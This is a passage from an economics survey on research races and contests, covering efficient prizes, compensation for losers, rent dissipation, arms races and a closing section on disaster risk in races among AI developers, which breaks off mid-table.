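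Deng and colleagues attribute this saving to rules under which early wins keep their value. If a player must instead win two battles in a row, a single loss erases the lead, and the contest uses up 68% of the prize. As the required number of consecutive wins grows, this share approaches 100%.

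## When do rivals do too little, and what rewards would make effort efficient?

So far in the running example, the winner has received the whole social value of the breakthrough, and each rival has worked too hard. Most winners keep only part of what their discovery is worth. Suppose the breakthrough is still worth 1 in total, but the winner gets a prize of only v and users get the rest. The planner's problem doesn't change, so efficient effort is still 0.270. Equilibrium effort falls as the prize shrinks, and below a certain prize it is too low.

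### The prize that gives efficient effort

With identical rivals, each developer still chooses x = v − U. Putting this into its asset equation gives

U = x² / (2(r + x)),

so the prize that leads to an effort of x is

v = x + x² / (2(r + x)).

The rivals choose the efficient effort of 0.270 when the winner keeps 0.270 + 0.099 = 0.369, or about 37%, of the social value. They do too much if the winner keeps more and too little if it keeps less.

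| Prize | Equilibrium effort of each | Effort gap | Value of the race to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.082 | −0.189 | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 0.154 | −0.117 | 0.696 |
| 0.369 | 0.270 | 0 | 0.730 |
| 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.089 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.608 |

At the threshold, the gain to users from a developer's success equals the loss to its rival, and the developer ignores both. A success today gives users 0.631, but they already expected a breakthrough eventually, and that prospect was worth 0.533, so they gain only 0.099. The rival loses its place in the race, which was also worth 0.099. With a larger prize, the rival loses more and users gain less.

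The efficient prize depends on the number of developers. A lone developer has no rivals to take the prize from, so any prize below the full social value leads to too little effort, as Arrow expected. The efficient prize is 0.274 with three developers and 0.139 with ten. It also falls as society becomes more patient, because delay does less harm and less effort is efficient. With two developers and a discount rate of 0.05, it is 0.280.

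The winner's efficient share of the social value falls as that value rises. If the social value doubles to 2, the efficient prize rises only to 0.56, or 28% of the social value. A prize of 1 would give efficient effort only if the social value were about 5.5. A large benefit to users therefore doesn't by itself show that rivals do too little research.

To set this prize, an authority would need to know the social value, the cost of effort, the discount rate and the number of rivals. Moderate mistakes do little harm once two developers are in the race. Setting the prize at 0.5 instead of 0.369 lowers the value of the race by only 0.010. The prize would have to fall to about 0.11 to reduce that value to its level under the full prize.

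Mistakes about set-up costs can matter more, because the efficient prize leaves each developer with an expected value of 0.099, compared with 0.304 under the full prize. If a laboratory costs 0.15 to set up, only one developer enters for a prize of 0.369. That developer's effort is then 0.189, about half of what the planner would want from a single laboratory.

### When the loser can copy the winner

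A loser that can imitate the discovery also gets something from it. Doraszelski considers the extreme case in which copying is immediate and free, so both firms receive the same payoff whoever succeeds. If that payoff is 0.23 and the discount rate is 0.05, each firm's effort is 0.0726, while the joint optimum is 0.1290.

Suppose the developers in the running example share the social value equally, getting 0.5 each. Equilibrium effort is then 0.152. Each developer bears the whole cost of its own effort but gets only half of the benefit, so it would like the other to do the work. If its rival raised its effort to 0.270, the developer's best reply would be to lower its own to 0.117. When the winner took everything, by contrast, a developer responded to a faster rival by working harder.

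Doraszelski calls a race a waiting game if the loser's payoff is more than the value of staying in the race, and a preemption game if it is less. If the two developers together receive exactly the social value, they do too little in a waiting game and too much in a preemption game. Free imitation can be better than perfect patent protection. In the example, the race is worth 0.695 with free imitation and 0.608 when the winner takes everything.

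### Free-riding on a shared technology

Firms in a research partnership or workers in a team may improve a technology that they all use rather than compete for a prize. Curello models such a group as identical agents who divide their time between using the technology and improving it, and who cannot see how hard the others are working. Equal effort is efficient, but in the only symmetric equilibrium everyone does less than the efficient amount or, at best, the same.

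A simple version of the model shows how large the shortfall can be. An agent who spends all its time using the technology earns the technology's current quality, q, per unit of time, and one who spends all its time improving it earns nothing. Improvements arrive at rate λ and raise quality by μ on average. Curello measures time so that the discount rate is 1, so near the point where research stops, full-time research is worth λμ to the agent who does it and nλμ to a group of n agents. In both cases, the agent doing the research forgoes q. The agents therefore stop when quality reaches λμ, whereas a planner would continue until it reached nλμ. With five agents, a λ of 10 and the average improvement in one of Curello's examples, the agents stop at a quality of about 0.6 and the planner at about 3.

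Some asymmetric equilibria are more efficient than the symmetric one, but better coordination has limited benefits. Curello proves that in every equilibrium, effort stops no later than it would if one agent worked alone. If improvement sizes are exponentially distributed and the agents are extremely patient, Curello's formulas imply that stopping at that point limits two agents to 82% of the efficient value and five agents to 45%.

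A small improvement can even make everyone worse off. It raises the return from using the technology, so all agents cut back on research, and the group may lose more from slower progress than it gains from the improvement. This happens only if improvements vary in size and if agents give up more by spending time on research when the technology is better. Curello then lets agents secretly discard an improvement after seeing its size. In the symmetric equilibrium, both effort and payoffs rise despite the wasted progress, because agents can avoid disclosing improvements that would lead the others to do less research.

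### Too few projects

Rivals may also do too little because competition after the discovery removes the winner's profit. *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies firms that can each run several projects with the same aim, each of which either succeeds or fails. If only one firm succeeds, it earns a profit of R. If two or more succeed, price competition passes the whole benefit, S, to consumers.

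An extra project therefore earns something only if every other project fails, whether the others belong to the same firm or to its rivals. So the number of firms does not affect how many projects the industry runs or how much effort goes into each. A planner also values an extra project only when all the others fail, but values it at S instead of R. A monopolist's profit, R, is usually smaller than the full benefit to consumers, S, so the market runs too few projects.

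For example, suppose that each project costs 0.05 and has a 50% chance of success, S is 1 and R is 0.5. A fourth project has a 6.25% chance of being the only one to succeed, so it is worth 0.0625 to the planner, which is more than it costs, but only 0.031 to a firm, which is less. The planner therefore runs four projects, while the market runs three.

Sah and Stiglitz also find that each project receives the efficient effort. In their model, a larger profit leads firms to start more projects without changing the effort they put into each. A subsidy that raised R to S would therefore correct the shortfall in the number of projects, and a larger one would produce too many.

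This result differs from the running example because all the projects here finish at the same time. A firm can't take the prize by finishing just before its rival, and if both succeed, neither gets anything. What the rival loses then goes to consumers rather than to the firm that caused the loss. If firms finish at different times and the first to finish gets an exclusive right, there is business stealing again.

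### Compensating the loser

A smaller prize corrects excessive effort by leaving more of the benefit to users. The developers can also keep the whole benefit and work efficiently if they divide it in the right way. The economist Dale Mortensen published a rule for dividing it in a 1982 paper that covered patent races. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), the rule is that whoever causes an event should receive the whole surplus from it, less compensation to those whom it harms.

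In a race, success harms the loser by ending its chance of winning. Let the winner keep w and the loser receive ℓ, with w + ℓ = W. If both places in the race are worth U, then V = 2U, and the planner's gain from a success is

W − V = (w − U) + (ℓ − U).

The first bracket is the winner's own gain, which determines its effort. The second is the change in the loser's position. The winner's gain equals the planner's only if the second bracket is zero, so the loser should receive what its place in the race was worth (ℓ = U).

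Under this rule, the developers make efficient efforts and share a total of 0.730, so each developer's place in the race is worth 0.365. The loser receives 0.365 and the winner keeps 0.635, so winning brings an extra 0.270, which is also the efficient effort.

The rule makes each developer indifferent to its rival's success. Each developer's best effort is therefore 0.270 however hard its rival works, so neither has to trust the other to go slowly.

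Other pairs of rewards also produce efficient effort. In the running example, they all satisfy

w = 0.369 + 0.730ℓ.

If the loser gets nothing, the winner's reward is the small prize described earlier. If the authority pays the loser more, it must also pay the winner more, or the developers will slow down. Doraszelski finds a similar range of rewards in a race with a social value of 0.23. A winner's prize of 0.112 with nothing for the loser makes effort efficient, but each firm's expected value is only 0.027, compared with 0.064 if the winner takes everything. Paying 0.158 to the winner and 0.073 to the loser also makes effort efficient, and it raises each firm's expected value to 0.073. Firms would therefore have reason to oppose the smaller prize and to welcome compensation for the loser.

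To set compensation, the authority needs much the same information as it does to set the smaller prize, since it has to work out what a place in the race is worth. Small errors again reduce the race's value only slightly. If the loser receives 0.3 and the winner 0.7, each developer exerts effort of 0.338 and the race is worth 0.724. If the loser receives 0.4, effort falls to 0.236 and the race is worth 0.728.

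A more serious problem is deciding who counts as a loser. A third developer who joined the race, did no work and waited for the compensation of 0.365 could expect a payoff of about 0.31 if the other two kept their efforts at 0.270. If the winner had to pay 0.365 to both this entrant and its real rival, it would keep only 0.270, less than either loser received. The two real developers would then cut their efforts to 0.084, so the authority has to limit who may claim compensation.

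The rule is harder to apply when a race has several steps, because each success should bring its own payments. In the two-step race, a laggard who draws level raises the total value under efficient efforts from 0.649 to 0.730. The laggard should gain only this increase of 0.081, so it would have to compensate the leader for the advantage the leader loses. To calculate these payments, the authority would need to see every intermediate result.

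### Sharing credit when success is uncertain

Wu asks how researchers should divide the rewards when they don't know whether a breakthrough is possible. Each can spend time on the joint project or on ordinary work with a steady income. The efficient plan is for everyone to work on the project at full capacity until their belief that it can succeed falls to a threshold, and then stop. Wu finds that they follow this plan in equilibrium only if a loser ends up exactly as well off as if everyone had stayed with ordinary work. This condition doesn't depend on the winner's reward, the number of researchers, or the speed at which breakthroughs arrive.

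Suppose two researchers each earn 1 a year from ordinary work, and a breakthrough would permanently raise their joint income from 2 a year to 4. If the breakthrough is possible, a full-time researcher achieves it at a rate of 0.2 a year. At a discount rate of 0.1, the extra income is worth 20. If the researchers believe the breakthrough is possible with probability p, a year of research is therefore worth 4p and costs 1 in lost income. They should give up when p falls to 0.25.

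If the researchers agree to share the income equally, each gains only 1 a year from a breakthrough. A year of research is then worth 2p to the one who does it, so they give up at a belief of 0.5, which is too early. If the winner takes all 4 and the loser gets nothing, Wu's bounds imply that they continue until the belief is between 0.125 and 0.167. Each keeps working when they would otherwise stop, for fear that the other will succeed and leave them with no income. The efficient contract gives the winner 3 and the loser 1. Winning then adds 2 a year to a researcher's income, the same amount that the breakthrough adds to the total.

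This agrees with Mortensen's rule, although the loser's payment looks different. In Wu's model, effort has a constant cost, so the researchers only have to decide when to stop. At that point, a place in the race is worth no more than ordinary work, so the loser should receive the value of ordinary work.

With convex costs, the payment also has to lead to the right effort before the race ends. If the technology in the running example may be impossible, and everyone can see how much effort the developers have made, the loser should receive what its place under the efficient plan would be worth if the technology were known to be possible. That is 0.361 when the belief that the technology is possible is 0.9, and 0.331 about five years later, when the belief has fallen to 0.5. The authority would therefore have to keep track of the belief.

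Wu's own rule requires less information. For example, a regulator that compensates losing firms in drug research needs to know how much income they lose when a better drug appears, and the discount rate if it pays them a lump sum. It doesn't need to know when the research began, how hard each firm worked or how likely success was. The firms don't have to see one another's efforts either. Firms abandon promising research too early if the payment is too high, and persist too long if it is too low. In the example with two researchers, raising a loser's income from 1 to 1.5 would make them give up at a belief of 0.33.

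Sometimes the losers should pay the winner. Wu imagines people fishing in a lake that may contain no fish. The first catch would show everyone that the lake has fish, so each person would rather wait for someone else to make it. They could fix this by putting money into a pot for whoever catches the first fish.

In a close collaboration, nobody may be able to tell whose work produced the breakthrough, or the partners may not want to name a winner. Wu shows that they can instead base rewards on each person's share of the effort at the moment of the breakthrough. In the example, each researcher would be guaranteed 1 a year, and they would divide the other 2 in proportion to their efforts at that moment. If both were working equally hard, each would receive 2, as under equal sharing. But anyone who slacked off would risk a smaller share, so both would keep working for as long as is efficient.

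These contracts don't work if some researchers are more productive per hour than others, because the efficient plan may then have them stop at different times, and a single bonus can't give them all the right incentive. It is less of a problem if researchers differ only in their available time, but each must then receive a guaranteed amount in proportion to that time.

### Choosing the prize and the finish line

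Even if an authority cannot fully compensate losers, it can still decide how much the winner gets and how far a developer must progress to win. Judd and colleagues model an authority that chooses both the stage at which a firm gets the exclusive right to continue and the prize, a share of the social benefit that the firm receives when it finishes. They consider two firms and innovations with five or ten stages.

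A single firm that receives the whole social benefit as its prize has the same objective as the planner, so it chooses the socially best effort for one firm. This helps explain why picking a firm at random is better than a race when the firms have similar costs and the prize causes no loss. But prizes usually cause some loss. A patent holder's high price keeps some people from using the invention, and a cash prize requires taxes that discourage other activity. The table gives the best rules for a five-stage innovation in one set of their computations. The loss is per unit of prize, and the prize and net value are percentages of the social benefit.

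| Loss per unit of prize | Equal costs: stages in race | Equal costs: prize | Equal costs: net value | One firm's costs double: stages in race | One firm's costs double: prize | One firm's costs double: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 87.7% | none | 100% | 84.9% |
| 0.1 | none | 34% | 83.0% | 5 | 20% | 82.4% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 10% | 81.3% | 4 | 16% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 75.5% | 3 | 10% | 72.3% |

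As the loss rises, the authority reduces the prize and relies on rivalry to keep the firms working. This can work because a firm may make more effort for the same prize when it has a rival. In the running example, a lone developer makes an effort of 0.189 for a prize of 0.369, while two rivals make 0.270 each.

When the firms' costs differ, a race also helps to select the better firm. In these computations, however, the authority chooses an earlier finish line if the prize causes a large loss. The earlier finish line keeps the weaker firm a threat, because in a long race for a small prize it would fall too far behind and the stronger firm would then slow down.

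The authority in this model knows the two possible cost levels but not which firm has which, so it offers both firms the same terms. It must also be able to verify that a firm has reached the chosen stage. Limiting the prize can reduce the result only slightly. With equal costs and no loss from the prize, an authority that can pay at most half of the social benefit achieves 87.1%, compared with 87.7% for the full prize. If it can pay at most 10%, it does best to hold a race over all five stages, which achieves 83.5%.

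If the authority counts only the gains to consumers and ignores the firms' costs, it always holds a race. In the same five-stage case, with equal costs and no loss from the prize, it sets the prize at 10% of the social benefit instead of 100%. Consumers keep more of the benefit but wait longer for it.

Whether one developer does better than a race between similar firms also depends on the technology. In the two-step version of the running example, choosing one developer at random for the full prize is worth 0.370, but a race over both steps is worth 0.408 if the authority cuts the prize to 0.4. Costs in the example rise steeply enough to make a second laboratory useful, and the smaller prize prevents much of the excessive effort. In a race with five or ten stages, rivals have more chances to repeat each other's work, which may be why Judd and colleagues found that one firm did better.

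## How is the gap measured when the race is an arms race?

In an arms race, the loser may end up worse off than if nobody had raced, because the winner can use the new weapon to take territory or dictate terms. Part of the winner's gain then comes from the loser, so the breakthrough adds less to the two sides' combined payoff than to the winner's own.

Some contests, such as a search for a vaccine, create value whoever wins, while others, such as a lawsuit over who owns a piece of land, only transfer it. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón says that a planner would stop many contests that only transfer value, such as a fight for a monopoly right, but might subsidize a contest that produces something useful, such as research. Many technology races both create and transfer value.

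### When the winner gains at the loser's expense

Suppose the winner in the running example gets a prize of 1, but the loser loses an amount t. The social value is 1 − t. If t is 0, this is the original race. If t is 1, the breakthrough moves 1 from the loser to the winner and creates no net value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 model of countries competing to build superintelligence, has a similar parameter called the winner's advantage. It distinguishes a cooperative race from one in which the loser becomes subordinate.

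Developer 1's asset equation becomes

rU₁ = x₁(1 − U₁) − x₂(t + U₁) − x₁²/2.

A success still replaces a place in the race with a prize of 1, so the developer still chooses x = 1 − U. But its place is now worth less, because the rival's success would bring a loss. For two identical developers, the equation reduces to

1.5x² − (0.9 + t)x − 0.1 = 0.

The planner solves the same problem as before with a social value of 1 − t.

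| Loser's loss t | Social value | Equilibrium effort of each | Efficient effort of each | Race value: rivals | Race value: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.696 | 0.270 | 0.608 | 0.730 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.846 | 0.228 | 0.309 | 0.522 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.321 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.158 | 0.116 | −0.315 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.317 | 0 | −0.635 | 0 |

A larger t widens the gap because it gives each developer more reason to win and the planner less reason to want the technology soon. At t = 0.5, the developers' spending uses up the whole value of the breakthrough. Beyond that point, their effort exceeds 1, and the last unit of effort costs more than the prize alone would justify. They still make that effort because success also ends the danger of losing.

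At t = 1, each developer expects to lose 0.317. Both would be better off if the race had never begun, but neither can bring that about alone. The table shows developer 1's expected value when it stops or chooses its best effort level, against a rival that stops or works at 1.317.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 stops | 0 | −0.929 |
| Developer 1 races | 0.642 | −0.317 |

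Racing is better for developer 1 in both columns. If the rival races, stopping almost guarantees defeat. Even if the rival slowed down once it had no competition, it would still work at 0.358, and developer 1 would still expect to lose 0.782. If the rival has stopped, developer 1 can win without rushing.

This is the structure of the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Fearon (2011) notes in *Arming and Arms Races* that it became a common model of arms races after the Second World War. He objects that it leaves out the accumulation of weapons and the choice of whether to attack. In his model, two states can each add one unit of arms per period and then decide whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as its opponent.

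If the states are patient and value conquest enough, both build until one more unanswered unit would no longer make an attack succeed. With m = 1.5, they stop at three units each. At two each, a state that built an unanswered third unit would reach the ratio of 1.5 it needs, but at three each, a fourth unit would raise the ratio to only 1.33. With m = 1.1, which makes attack easier, they build eleven each.

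Neither state attacks in this equilibrium, so both pay for weapons they never use. A planner who could prevent attacks would have them build none. But a state that stopped early on its own would invite an attack, as in the running example. In a richer version of the model, the states may fight at the outset, because building up to a stable level would cost more than peace is worth.

### Contests over a fixed prize

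If effort affects only who gets the prize, the date no longer matters and a race reduces to a static contest. Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture an existing gain, such as a monopoly licence. Each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Suppose that the prize is 1 and each unit of effort costs 1. A little more effort by one contestant raises its chance of winning at a rate equal to the rivals' total effort divided by the square of everyone's total. The contestant adds effort until this rate falls to 1. With n identical contestants, each therefore spends (n − 1)/n², and together they spend

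(n − 1)/n.

This share, called rent dissipation, is 50% with two contestants and approaches 100% as their number grows. The planner would have them spend nothing and draw lots, so all their spending is waste.

With the running example's quadratic cost, x²/2, Corchón's general condition for equilibrium implies that each of the n contestants exerts effort √(n − 1)/n. Rent dissipation is then half as large as it is with linear cost.

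| Contestants | Linear cost: effort of each | Linear cost: rent dissipation | Quadratic cost: effort of each | Quadratic cost: rent dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.500 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.222 | 67% | 0.471 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.160 | 80% | 0.400 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.090 | 90% | 0.300 | 45% |

Quadratic cost reduces waste because extra money buys less and less influence over the result.

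More convex costs don't always reduce waste. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) study people who take costly actions to show their ability, such as passing a difficult exam. Making the exam harder, or its cost more convex, doesn't change the share of the benefit that they spend on showing it. Able people distinguish themselves by the cost they are willing to bear, so they choose a lower score that costs them as much as before. With a single prize and evenly distributed abilities, the share wasted is again (n − 1)/n.

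The efforts under quadratic cost are nearly the same as in the version of the running example where developers pay once at the start (0.498 for two rivals and 0.296 for ten). The reason is that a developer's expected discounted prize in that race is

x₁ / (r + x₁ + x₂),

which is Tullock's formula with the discount rate as an extra contestant. If this contestant "wins", nobody gets the prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the same device in models of war, where a victory for "Nature" stands for a draw. Baye and Hoppe (2003) treat the connection more generally in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*.

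Nearly identical behaviour can waste very different amounts. Two rivals who each work at about 0.5 spend about 0.25 in total. In the static contest, all of it is wasted. In the race with payment at the start, the same effort also brings the technology forward, so society loses only 0.11 compared with what it would get at the efficient effort of 0.260. An observer who saw only the rivals' efforts and budgets would need to know how the breakthrough affects the loser and everyone else to tell the two cases apart.

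### More than the prize is worth

Dissipation is greater when effort decides the result with certainty. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) studies the all-pay auction, in which whoever spends most wins. No fixed level of spending can be an equilibrium, because a rival could win by spending slightly more. The contestants randomize instead, and their total spending on average equals the value of the prize, however many contestants there are. With two, each is equally likely to spend any amount from nothing to the full value of the prize. Hillman and Samet find that contestants who dislike risk spend less.

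A contestant in that model can stay out and lose nothing, but in an arms race staying out means losing t. Each side therefore competes for 1 + t, the difference between winning and losing. At t = 1, two contestants with linear cost spend a total of 1, the whole prize, under Tullock's formula, and 2 if the highest spender always wins. Hillman and Samet cite a similar result by Appelbaum and Katz for contests in which the losers pay the winner, where contestants spend partly to avoid paying.

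An arms race also reduces what there is to fight over if weapons take resources away from production. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, two sides divide their resources between "guns" and "butter", then compete for all the butter under Tullock's formula. Two identical sides each put half their resources into guns, so they produce half as much butter as they could. This happens even if they settle without fighting, because each side's guns also determine what it gets in a settlement.

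If one side is more productive, it arms less, because it gives up more butter for each gun. Suppose both sides have the same resources but one is four times as productive. By the model's formulas, the more productive side buys half as many guns as its rival and has a one in three chance of winning. Together they again lose half of the output they could have had without guns.

### When a small effort doesn't win everything

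Peace can never be an equilibrium under Tullock's formula. If nobody makes any effort, each of two contestants has a 50% chance, and either could raise its own chance to 100% with an arbitrarily small effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considers this unrealistic, since countries do sometimes live in peace or surrender without a fight. He proposes that the chance of winning should depend on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio:

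p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁))).

The number k measures how much a given lead in effort matters. A side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning, or keeps some share of the prize, because it is hard for a conqueror to find and seize everything.

In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is 100, k is 0.04 and a unit of effort costs 1. Starting from peace, one unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. That increase is worth 1, the same as the effort costs, so neither side gains by arming. With Tullock's formula, each side would spend 25. In another example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but keeps a 6.7% chance of winning.

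Peace in these examples depends on linear cost. With the running example's quadratic cost, the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, so both sides always make some effort. If the prize is 1, each of two contestants chooses an effort of k/4 when k is moderate. At k = 1, each chooses 0.25 and rent dissipation is 6%. At k = 2, each chooses 0.5 and rent dissipation is 25%, the same as under Tullock's formula.

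The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal, but there is little evidence to guide it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates for conflict. Both formulas can be derived by treating luck as random errors of a certain kind, which are added to each side's effort in the difference form and multiply it in the ratio form. In the running example, the ratio form follows from independent, memoryless breakthroughs, so it isn't an extra assumption.

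Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that Tullock's formula also implicitly assumes that extra effort by the side making more always reduces the effect of the other side's effort. This may suit a race with strong patents, but if the leader's research leaks out, it may make the follower's work more productive. Their alternative formula allows both cases. When costs are known, expected effort is greatest if the leader's effort reduces the effect of the follower's to an intermediate degree.

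### Measuring the gap in the running example

The next table gives several measures of the gap, with rent dissipation based on expected discounted spending.

| Measure | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium effort divided by efficient effort | 2.6 | 5.6 | undefined |
| Expected wait, rivals | 0.72 years | 0.50 years | 0.38 years |
| Expected wait, planner | 1.85 years | 2.79 years | no breakthrough |
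| Lost value | 0.121 | 0.321 | 0.635 |
| Lost value as a share of efficient value | 17% | 100% | undefined |
| Rent dissipation, rivals | 32% | 48% | 63% |
| Rent dissipation, planner | 11% | 7% | 0% |
| Payment from winner to loser that closes the gap | 0.365 | 0.660 | 1 |

In the original race, where t = 0, the rivals work 2.6 times as hard as they should but lose only 17% of the value they could have had. These figures are consistent because, with two developers and this cost function, the lost value is exactly

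(effort gap)² / (r + total effort).

The effort gap of 0.426 wastes its square, 0.181, per year of the race. The race lasts about 1/(0.1 + 1.392) = 0.67 discounted years, so the total discounted waste is 0.121. The rivals spend more than six times as much per year as the planner would, but they finish sooner, so their total discounted spending is less than three times as high. They also get the technology earlier, which offsets part of the extra cost.

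Because the formula squares the gap, small gaps do very little harm. Moderate mistakes in setting the prize do little harm for the same reason. Too little effort can be about as harmful as too much. If each developer's effort were about 0.105, which is the efficient level divided by 2.6, the race would lose 12% of its value.

In Doraszelski's two examples, firms that make almost twice the efficient effort lose only 12% of their joint value, and firms that make little more than half the efficient effort lose 5%. He calls both losses rent dissipation, although the firms in the second example spend too little. Under the more usual definition, firms that spent nothing would have the lowest dissipation.

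If a race creates value, that definition requires a comparison with the planner. In the running example at t = 0, the rivals spend 32% of the prize, but the planner would spend 11%. Spending equals waste only if the effort produces nothing useful, as at t = 1, where the dissipation and the lost value are both 0.635. Even then, actual spending may differ from what the theory predicts. Lobbyists often spend far less than the value of what they seek, a puzzle that Dickson et al. call the "Tullock Paradox". Contestants in experiments, however, often spend more than the equilibrium amount.

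The ratio of efforts has a different weakness, which is that it can rise faster than the lost value. As t approaches 1, efficient effort approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit, although the lost value never exceeds 0.635. The ratio is undefined at t = 1. A similar problem arises when the discount rate is low. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 in the original race raises the ratio from 2.6 to 7.0, but raises the share of value lost only from 17% to 27%.

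Measuring the loss as a share of efficient value doesn't solve this. Computer scientists and some economists use the "price of anarchy", the efficient value divided by the value in the worst equilibrium. It is 1.20 at t = 0, but at t = 0.5 the rivals' race is worth nothing, so the ratio is again undefined. *Terminal Ranking Games* (2019), which studies the price of anarchy in a contest over final rankings, excludes rewards that depend only on rank, because with such rewards the planner could achieve the best result simply by prescribing zero effort. It is therefore safer to report an arms race's effort gap and lost value as amounts rather than as ratios.

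Lost value can also include harm that continues after the contest. Corchón considers firms competing for a monopoly. With a linear demand curve and constant production costs, the monopolist's high price loses 25% of the value that the market could create. If the firms also spend the entire monopoly profit competing for the monopoly, the total loss is 75%. With two firms, linear effort costs and Tullock's formula, they spend half the profit, and the total loss is 50%.

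### The tax that would close the gap

Another way to measure the gap is the size of the change in incentives that would remove it. In the original race, lowering the prize from 1 to 0.369 would remove the gap. A tax of 0.631 a year on each unit of effort would have the same effect, because a unit of effort brings in the prize at a rate of 1 a year. The tax would raise an expected 0.533 in total.

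A tax of only 0.365 would be enough if each developer received the tax its rival paid. The rival's work would then bring the developer some income as well as threaten its place in the race. This transfer has the same effect on incentives as the earlier compensation rule, under which the winner pays the loser 0.365.

A tax works less well in an arms race. Suppose t = 1 and the authority sets the tax at 1, the full value of the prize, so that trying to win brings no profit. If both sides have stopped, neither has a reason to start again. But there is another equilibrium in which each works at 0.6 and expects to lose 0.6, because each fears the other will win. The tax must exceed about 1.41 before stopping is the only equilibrium.

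A payment of 1 from the winner to the loser would remove the fear of losing as well as the prize, so it would end the race at a lower rate than the tax. But the payment is hardest to enforce in an arms race, because a state that had just gained a decisive weapon would have little reason to compensate the state it had defeated. The tax has a similar problem, since no authority over both states exists to collect it.

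### Efficient compared with what?

Every measure of the gap depends on a benchmark, and three are common. The most demanding is a planner who can choose any effort for each developer and counts everyone's gains and losses. A more limited planner, like Whitmeyer's, has to treat all developers alike. The third benchmark is the efforts a cartel would choose to maximise the developers' joint profit. In the original race all three give an effort of 0.270, because the developers are identical and nobody outside the race gains or loses.

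Requiring equal efforts changes the measured gap when developers are in different positions. The two-step race with one developer ahead is worth 0.586 to the rivals, 0.649 to a planner who can set a different effort for each developer, and 0.617 to a planner who must set equal efforts. Measured against the equal-effort planner, the loss from rivalry appears about half as large. The rest of the loss comes from dividing the work too equally, which a common rule can't correct.

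Because a cartel ignores outsiders, using joint profit as the benchmark can reverse the sign of the gap. If users gained 9 from a breakthrough that gives the winner a prize of 1, the planner would choose an effort of 0.951 for each developer, while the cartel would choose 0.270. Rivals would each choose 0.696, which is below the planner's level but far above the cartel's.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a race among three AI laboratories with a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. In an illustrative calibration, the rule lengthens a critical period of development from 18 months to 69. Gan notes that the rule differs from a social optimum because it leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond what the laboratories have at stake.

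People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the gap if they give different weights to the contestants and to those who benefit from the winner's quality. Corchón's welfare measure gives the beneficiaries a weight of α and the contestants 1 − α. Suppose two contestants have quadratic costs and compete for a prize of 1, and quality equals effort. Under Tullock's formula, each chooses an effort of 0.5. If only the contestants count, the efficient effort is zero and all their effort is waste. If the two groups have equal weight, the efficient effort is 0.5 and there is no gap.

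The benchmark also depends on what the planner knows. Suppose two contestants value a prize at 3 and 1, and compete under Tullock's formula with linear cost. The one who values it more spends more and wins with probability 3/4. Together they spend 0.75, which leaves a combined expected payoff of 1.75. A planner who knew their values would give the prize to the first contestant and achieve 3, so the contest wastes 1.25 by that benchmark. A planner who didn't know could toss a coin and achieve 2 on average, which reduces the measured waste to 0.25. Corchón mentions the long conflict in Spain between migrant shepherds and farmers, where the tendency of contests to favour whoever values the prize more may have mattered. The Crown favoured the shepherds, whose syndicate paid it large amounts of gold, and some scholars argue that the shepherds also made the more valuable use of the land.

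In an arms race, each government may count only its own side's payoff. By that standard, neither is making too much effort, because each has chosen its best reply to the other. At t = 1, a planner who controlled both sides but served only side 1 would stop side 2 and have side 1 continue at 0.358. The efficient effort of zero is the right benchmark only for someone who counts both sides' losses.

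## What if faster progress endangers everyone?

The races discussed so far could go wrong only by costing too much or by hurting the loser. Some technologies might also cause a catastrophe that hurts every developer, including the leader. The disaster hazard is the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time. Several recent papers, all about AI, add a disaster hazard to a race. Nobody has measured this hazard for advanced AI, so the papers' numerical results follow from assumed inputs.

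A hazard that the developers' efforts don't affect works like impatience. Suppose that in the running example the risk of disaster is 0.1 a year until someone succeeds, and a disaster simply ends the race. This is equivalent to raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.2. The planner speeds up to 0.358 and the rivals to 0.719, with a much larger increase for the planner.

The planner has a reason to slow down if effort itself is dangerous. Suppose that a developer working at x adds x²/10 a year to the hazard, and that a disaster ends the race and costs each developer a further L. The square makes fast work more dangerous for each breakthrough it produces. (If the hazard were simply proportional to effort, the chance that the disaster came before the breakthrough would be the same at any speed.) Each of two identical rivals now chooses

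x = v − U − (x/5)(U + L),

while the planner chooses

x = W − V − (x/5)(V + 2L).

The last term is the expected harm from a little more effort. A developer counts the loss of its own place in the race and its own L, while the planner counts both developers' losses.

| Loss L to each developer | Equilibrium effort of each | Efficient effort of each | Effort gap | Chance of disaster: rivals | Chance of disaster: planner | Lost value |
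|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 0.696 | 0.270 | 0.426 | 0 | 0 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.210 | 0.386 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 0.168 |
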